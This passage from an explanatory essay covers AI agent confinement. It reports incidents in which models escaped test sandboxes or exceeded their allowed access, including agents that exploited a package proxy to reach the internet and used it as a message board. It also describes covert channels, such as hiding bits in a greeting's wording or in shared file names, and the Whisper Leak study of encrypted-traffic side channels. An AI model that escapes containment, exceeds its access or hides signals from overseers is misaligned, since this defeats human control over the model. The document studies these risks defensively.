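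*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for internal evaluations. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), adds that this applies to all internal evaluations and will last until Anthropic is confident it can control its agents. Anthropic also said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

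The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a more serious incident. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

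In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had reduced some access permissions, removed several internal applications and improved the barriers between its riskiest work and the web. On September 20, an internal research model nevertheless reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* explains that the model had found a gap in the filter for domain-name lookups, the same type of traffic that made the ping command a problem in Claude Code. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

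OpenAI announced in October that it would train its frontier models without live internet access, citing the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security (IANS, *Rogue AI threat*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with sandboxed environments for the research stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

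A fast stop limits the damage from a long attack on another company's computers, but it does much less to protect a short secret. Suppose monitoring takes 15 minutes to notice a leak, as it may have in September, and someone orders the stop at once. The leak then lasts up to 15 × 60 + 35 = 935 seconds. At 1 bit per second, the old Department of Defense limit for most applications, that is enough time to leak three 256-bit keys, and the takeover decision, a single bit, would leak in the first second.

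### Weak rules and faulty enforcement

In the Cowork case, the proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule was too weak. In OpenAI's September case, the model was not supposed to reach an outside chatbot at all, and the filter failed to stop it. News coverage tends to describe all such incidents as escapes, which hides this important difference.

| Case | Intended limit | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
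| Upload from Cowork | Contact only listed domains | The rule was too weak: it ignored the account |
| Claude Code at startup | Run a project's code only after the user trusts the folder | Faulty enforcement: some code ran before the question |
| Claude evaluations reported in July 2026 | No internet access | Faulty enforcement: a configuration error left it on |
| OpenAI's research model in September 2026 | No contact with outside services | Faulty enforcement: the filter had a gap |
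| UK cybersecurity test | Internet allowed, but only for the test | Nothing outside the model enforced the second half |

The last row is partly an inference, because the account of the test describes an intended scope but no network rule to enforce it.

Outside researchers reported three flaws of the startup type in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, a project's settings file could run a command before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. The rule was sensible, so Anthropic only had to make Claude Code read the settings after asking. Anthropic warns of a similar error with mounted folders. A folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere, so the software has to follow the link before checking whether the file is inside the folder. If it checks first, the link can pass the check and still lead to a file outside the folder.

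In the July incidents, the restriction on internet access existed only in Claude's instructions. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

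Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. The company now asks evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic's clusters now block outbound traffic by default, so a forgotten setting is more likely to stop work than to open a connection.

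Such tests are good at finding faulty enforcement, since a tester can request something forbidden and see whether it goes through, but they can easily miss a weak rule. In Cowork's case, a tester who tried a thousand unlisted domains would have had every request refused and learned nothing about uploads to strangers' accounts. To find that problem, someone has to ask what a person could do with each domain on the list.

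Anthropic's May report treats the Cowork leak as evidence that custom software is usually the weakest part of a system, because well-tested components such as the virtual machine held while Anthropic's own proxy failed. That seems only half right. The same report says that the sandbox worked as intended, and an older, better-tested proxy with the same list of allowed domains would also have let the upload through. Even a proof as strong as seL4's would have guaranteed only that the proxy checked domains correctly. The lesson fits the startup flaws much better.

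### Narrowing a permission or removing it

Ana's company could respond to the Cowork case by restricting what her assistant may do on the network or by removing its network access. The table compares these options, assuming that the software enforces each limit correctly and that the assistant already knows about the takeover.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What can still reach outsiders | Work it prevents |
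|---|---|---|---|
| Only listed domains | No direct contact with other domains | Anything that a listed service can pass on | Using unlisted services |
| Listed domains, and only with Ana's accounts | No uploads to strangers' accounts on those services | What Ana's accounts share, and what each service can see | The above, plus work with other accounts |
| No network connection | No network traffic from the assistant | What Ana or other programs pass on | Web search, live prices and sending messages |

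Narrowing access lets the assistant keep doing most of its useful work, but somebody has to foresee every function that could carry data. Removing the connection avoids that problem for the network, because the company doesn't need to know what an outside service can do if the assistant can't reach it. It also stops implicit flows to that service. For example, the assistant's choice between two pages can carry one bit only if it can open at least one of them.

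Removing the network connection makes some work impossible. An assistant without one can summarize the files in Ana's folder but can't check an online calendar to see whether a meeting room is free. A laboratory can give a model saved web pages, but it can't use them to measure how well the model searches today's web.

Removing a connection can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, so it asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable. If Ana's assistant has an impossible task and no network, it may try everything else it can reach.

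Neither company has gone as far as Lampson's total isolation, which forbids calls to any other program. In its guidance for evaluations, Anthropic allows one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and advises keeping the access keys outside the test environment. Files leaked from Cowork through the same kind of connection. Without access to the service, an evaluator who doesn't have a copy of the model couldn't run the test.

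An offline agent also shares resources with other agents. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI whose only permitted outside connection was a proxy that supplied software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used them to reach the internet. They also used the proxy as a message board to divide up work. An internal team saw one of the posts in late May but did nothing, and OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy.

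OpenAI has since had its strongest models attack its new offline environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found weaknesses that included new paths to the internet, escapes from hardened virtual machines, and communication between isolated tasks. Van Vleck's conclusion about Multics, that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, would have predicted the communication between tasks.

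This matters for confinement because an agent without network access can still send information out through another agent. Suppose Ana's company cuts off her mail assistant's network access but lets it share a folder with a scheduling assistant that can send invitations. The mail assistant can leave a file whose name depends on the takeover, and the scheduling assistant can use that name to decide whether to invite Ben or Carla. To prevent this, the company has to cut off network access for both assistants or control what passes between them.

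Even a single offline assistant produces output for Ana to use. If it drafts a message to Ben and she sends it herself, Ben gets everything in the draft. Ana would notice a sentence about the takeover, but probably not which of eight equally natural greetings the assistant had picked, and that choice can carry 3 bits of information.

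## What encrypted traffic reveals: the Whisper Leak study

Even if an assistant connects only to its model provider, other people can learn something from that connection. Encryption hides the words but not the length or timing of each message. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used only sizes and times to infer whether someone had asked a chatbot about a particular topic. A rule on tool calls can't prevent this leak, because it doesn't need a tool call.

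### Sizes and times

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most chatbots *stream* the answer, which means they send each token or small group of tokens immediately so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, scrambles each message but adds only a fixed amount C to its length:

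size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

Suppose Ana asks her assistant about the takeover, each token travels in its own message, and C is 100 bytes. The answer "The takeover is on" then produces messages of 103, 109, 103 and 103 bytes. If the last word is "off", the last message has 104 bytes. An observer who knew which sentence to expect could learn the decision from that one-byte difference. Real answers vary much more, so an observer has to look for statistical patterns. The time between messages also helps, because some tokens take longer to produce than others.

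The observer could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They only need to record traffic, without ever contacting Ana or her assistant.

This is a side channel, not a covert channel, because nobody has to send a signal on purpose. The assistant can be honest and make no mistakes. (The same traffic can also serve as a covert channel. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes a planted add-on that makes an agent shape its traffic on purpose.)

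Even Fred Schneider's rule against sending after reading doesn't prevent this leak, because the assistant's software still has to send the mail to the model and receive an answer, and someone on Ana's Wi-Fi can measure both transmissions.

### The experiment

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions once each. They did this with 28 models, recording up to 21,716 encrypted conversations per model, and trained classifiers to pick out the target topic. They reserved 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

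*Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The researchers' score, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the two across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% here. The table shows the best result for five of the models, all now old.

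| Model | Tokens per message | Sizes and times | Sizes alone | Times alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% |

Thirteen models scored at least 98%, and 17 scored above 97%. The text of "Whisper Leak" puts 17 models above 98%, which doesn't match its table. Packet sizes revealed much more than timing when each token traveled separately, but timing could be just as useful when the provider grouped tokens.

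### One conversation in 10,000

Almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, but in real traffic such conversations would be rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a mix with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that an observer could find 20% of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms for 17 models, and 50% for eight of those models.

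Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, cautions that these are projections from limited data. This matters because even a classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1 in 3,900, or 2.6 per 10,000 unrelated conversations. In traffic with one target conversation for every 10,000 unrelated ones, a classifier with that rate that found 20% of the targets would make only 0.2 correct flags for every 2.6 false alarms, so about 7% of its flags would be right.

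The mix of topics was also artificial. The unrelated questions were about topics like rainbows and coding courses, so the experiment doesn't show how well a classifier could distinguish money laundering from a closer topic like tax fraud. An observer would need to collect thousands of conversations with the same model beforehand.

It may be relatively easy to find out which model someone uses. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only encrypted traffic to identify which of ten models had produced an answer, and they were right more than 95% of the time.

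Other limits of the experiment probably make the risk look smaller than it is. Each conversation contained a single question, and longer conversations may reveal more. When McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew.

For Ana's company, the most realistic danger is that an observer notices a sudden run of questions about mergers. An investor might guess from the topic alone that the takeover is going ahead, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone could tell whether it is.

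### Padding, batching and extra packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defense | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in jumps |
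| Add fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically 2–3 times the traffic |

"Whisper Leak" measures padding on Microsoft's live service and simulates the other two defenses on recorded traffic. It gives no figures for how much data padding adds or how much delay batching causes, but the delay is easy to estimate. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, the first token in a group of five waits 0.08 seconds for the other four.

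For most of the other models in the simulation, batching worked much better, and sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But some real services that already grouped tokens were still vulnerable. Alibaba's two Qwen 2.5 models sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the classifiers scored at least 99% on them.

Random padding hides less when an observer can average over many messages. If each message gets between 0 and 31 extra bytes, with every length equally likely, the padding has a standard deviation of about 9.2 bytes, which hides the length of a single token well. Over 200 messages, the uncertainty about the average falls to 9.2 / √200 ≈ 0.65 bytes. Padding also doesn't hide when messages are sent. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that timing and accumulated sizes explain why their classifier still did so well despite the padding.

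A provider could instead make all messages the same size and send them at a fixed rate, which is close to Lampson's masking. To hide the length of the answer, it would also have to send the same number of messages every time. If every answer took 1,000 messages at 50 per second, even a one-word reply would take 20 seconds to send. Ana could read the reply immediately, but an agent would have to wait the full 20 seconds before its next step, because acting sooner would reveal that the answer was short.

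### What the providers did

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to streamed responses, and Mistral does something similar. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

Microsoft says its padding weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. That may be true when an observer is searching a huge number of conversations for a rare topic, but a score of 92.9% is still far better than guessing. The padding might protect people much less if the observer already suspects them, because the observer then has far fewer conversations to sort through.

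Many services may have had no such protection. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defenses in only one. Companies that build on another company's model often can't add padding themselves, because that requires changing how the model's answers are streamed. In tests on medical and legal conversations, the researchers identified the topic about 90% of the time and recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation.

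*NetEcho* appeared in October 2025, so it can't show how well the newest fixes work. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the four providers' protections in 2026.

### Traffic from agents

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because each tool can add its own pattern. For example, an agent that opens a web page has to look up the site's address and download the page. An observer might therefore learn what an agent is doing even if the model's provider hides the length of every token.

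*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic between users and agents that run on a provider's servers. The researchers distinguished five types of behavior with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents someone was using with 86.7% accuracy. They also tried to infer users' occupations from which agents those users chose. With three guesses among 12 categories, they were right for 69.1% of 49 real participants, compared with 25% for random guesses.

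An agent that uses the web can still reveal what you asked through its traffic, even if the model runs on your own computer. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70–140 domains while researching a question. They used the network addresses and times of the visits to recover over 73% of what they call the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' requests.

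The most detailed measurements of tool-using agents come from *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), which recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, grouped into five scenarios such as answering general questions, assessing scientific evidence and misusing computers. *ANT* tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on runs held out of the training data, with network addresses hidden.

The best method identified the scenario 72.7% of the time, and the worst 43.1%. Always guessing the most common scenario in the collection would be right about a third of the time. The methods often confused the general question and scientific evidence scenarios, since both involve searching and then writing an answer.

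Individual steps were harder to recognize. The eight methods tested on this picked the correct group of actions from 47 options in 35.5–46.2% of cases. Always guessing "search" would score 25%, because searches made up a quarter of the test steps. An observer would learn much less from these methods than from the agent's log, but that may be enough to tell whether Ana's assistant is researching something.

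Li and colleagues also removed all the traffic between the agent and its model. After retraining, the same eight methods still identified the scenario 39.2–62.7% of the time. Better padding by the model's provider would therefore stop only part of the leak.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal what groups of agents are working on. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of two to five agents work on ten types of task, such as fixing software, analyzing contracts and bargaining. From the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, a classifier identified the type of task about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. (The paper's abstract reports up to 90.7%.) With traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5–78% of the time, depending on how the team was organized.

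When the researchers removed message-size information, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the type of task fell to 54–58.7%. They conclude that padding alone wouldn't hide what a team is doing, because the rhythm of its work also reveals it. However, all the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier chose only among task types it had trained on. When they trained it on one way of organizing the team and tested it on another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

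Real observers would face more variety than that. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorized agents, notes that traffic analysis requires access to the network path and separate training for each agent and provider. Even then, the analysis gives only probable answers.

### Who can fix it

The model's provider has to fix the leak that comes from streaming, since its servers decide how to divide and pad each answer. Customers can help by turning streaming off, which Microsoft also suggests. An eavesdropper then sees only the total size of the answer and the time it took. Chatbot users would have to wait for the complete answer before seeing any of it, but this matters much less for an agent, because nobody needs to read its tool requests word by word.

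The provider can't hide the traffic generated by tools running on Ana's computer. Her company would have to do that at the network level, for example by routing everything through a relay that sends data in fixed sizes at fixed times. The relay would have to handle downloads from every website the assistant visits, slowing them down or adding dummy data. A VPN, which carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel, would hide the websites' addresses from someone on Ana's Wi-Fi, but an ordinary VPN doesn't disguise the size and timing of the traffic.

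A gate can't stop this leak, because it doesn't control how the model's answer travels to the agent. The proofs for seL4 and FIDES don't cover the leak either, because they leave out timing. A gate can even add to the leak, because when it refuses a call, the tool produces no traffic and the agent usually calls the model again. If the gate refuses a message only when the takeover email is in the mailbox, someone on Ana's Wi-Fi might be able to detect the refusal without decrypting anything.
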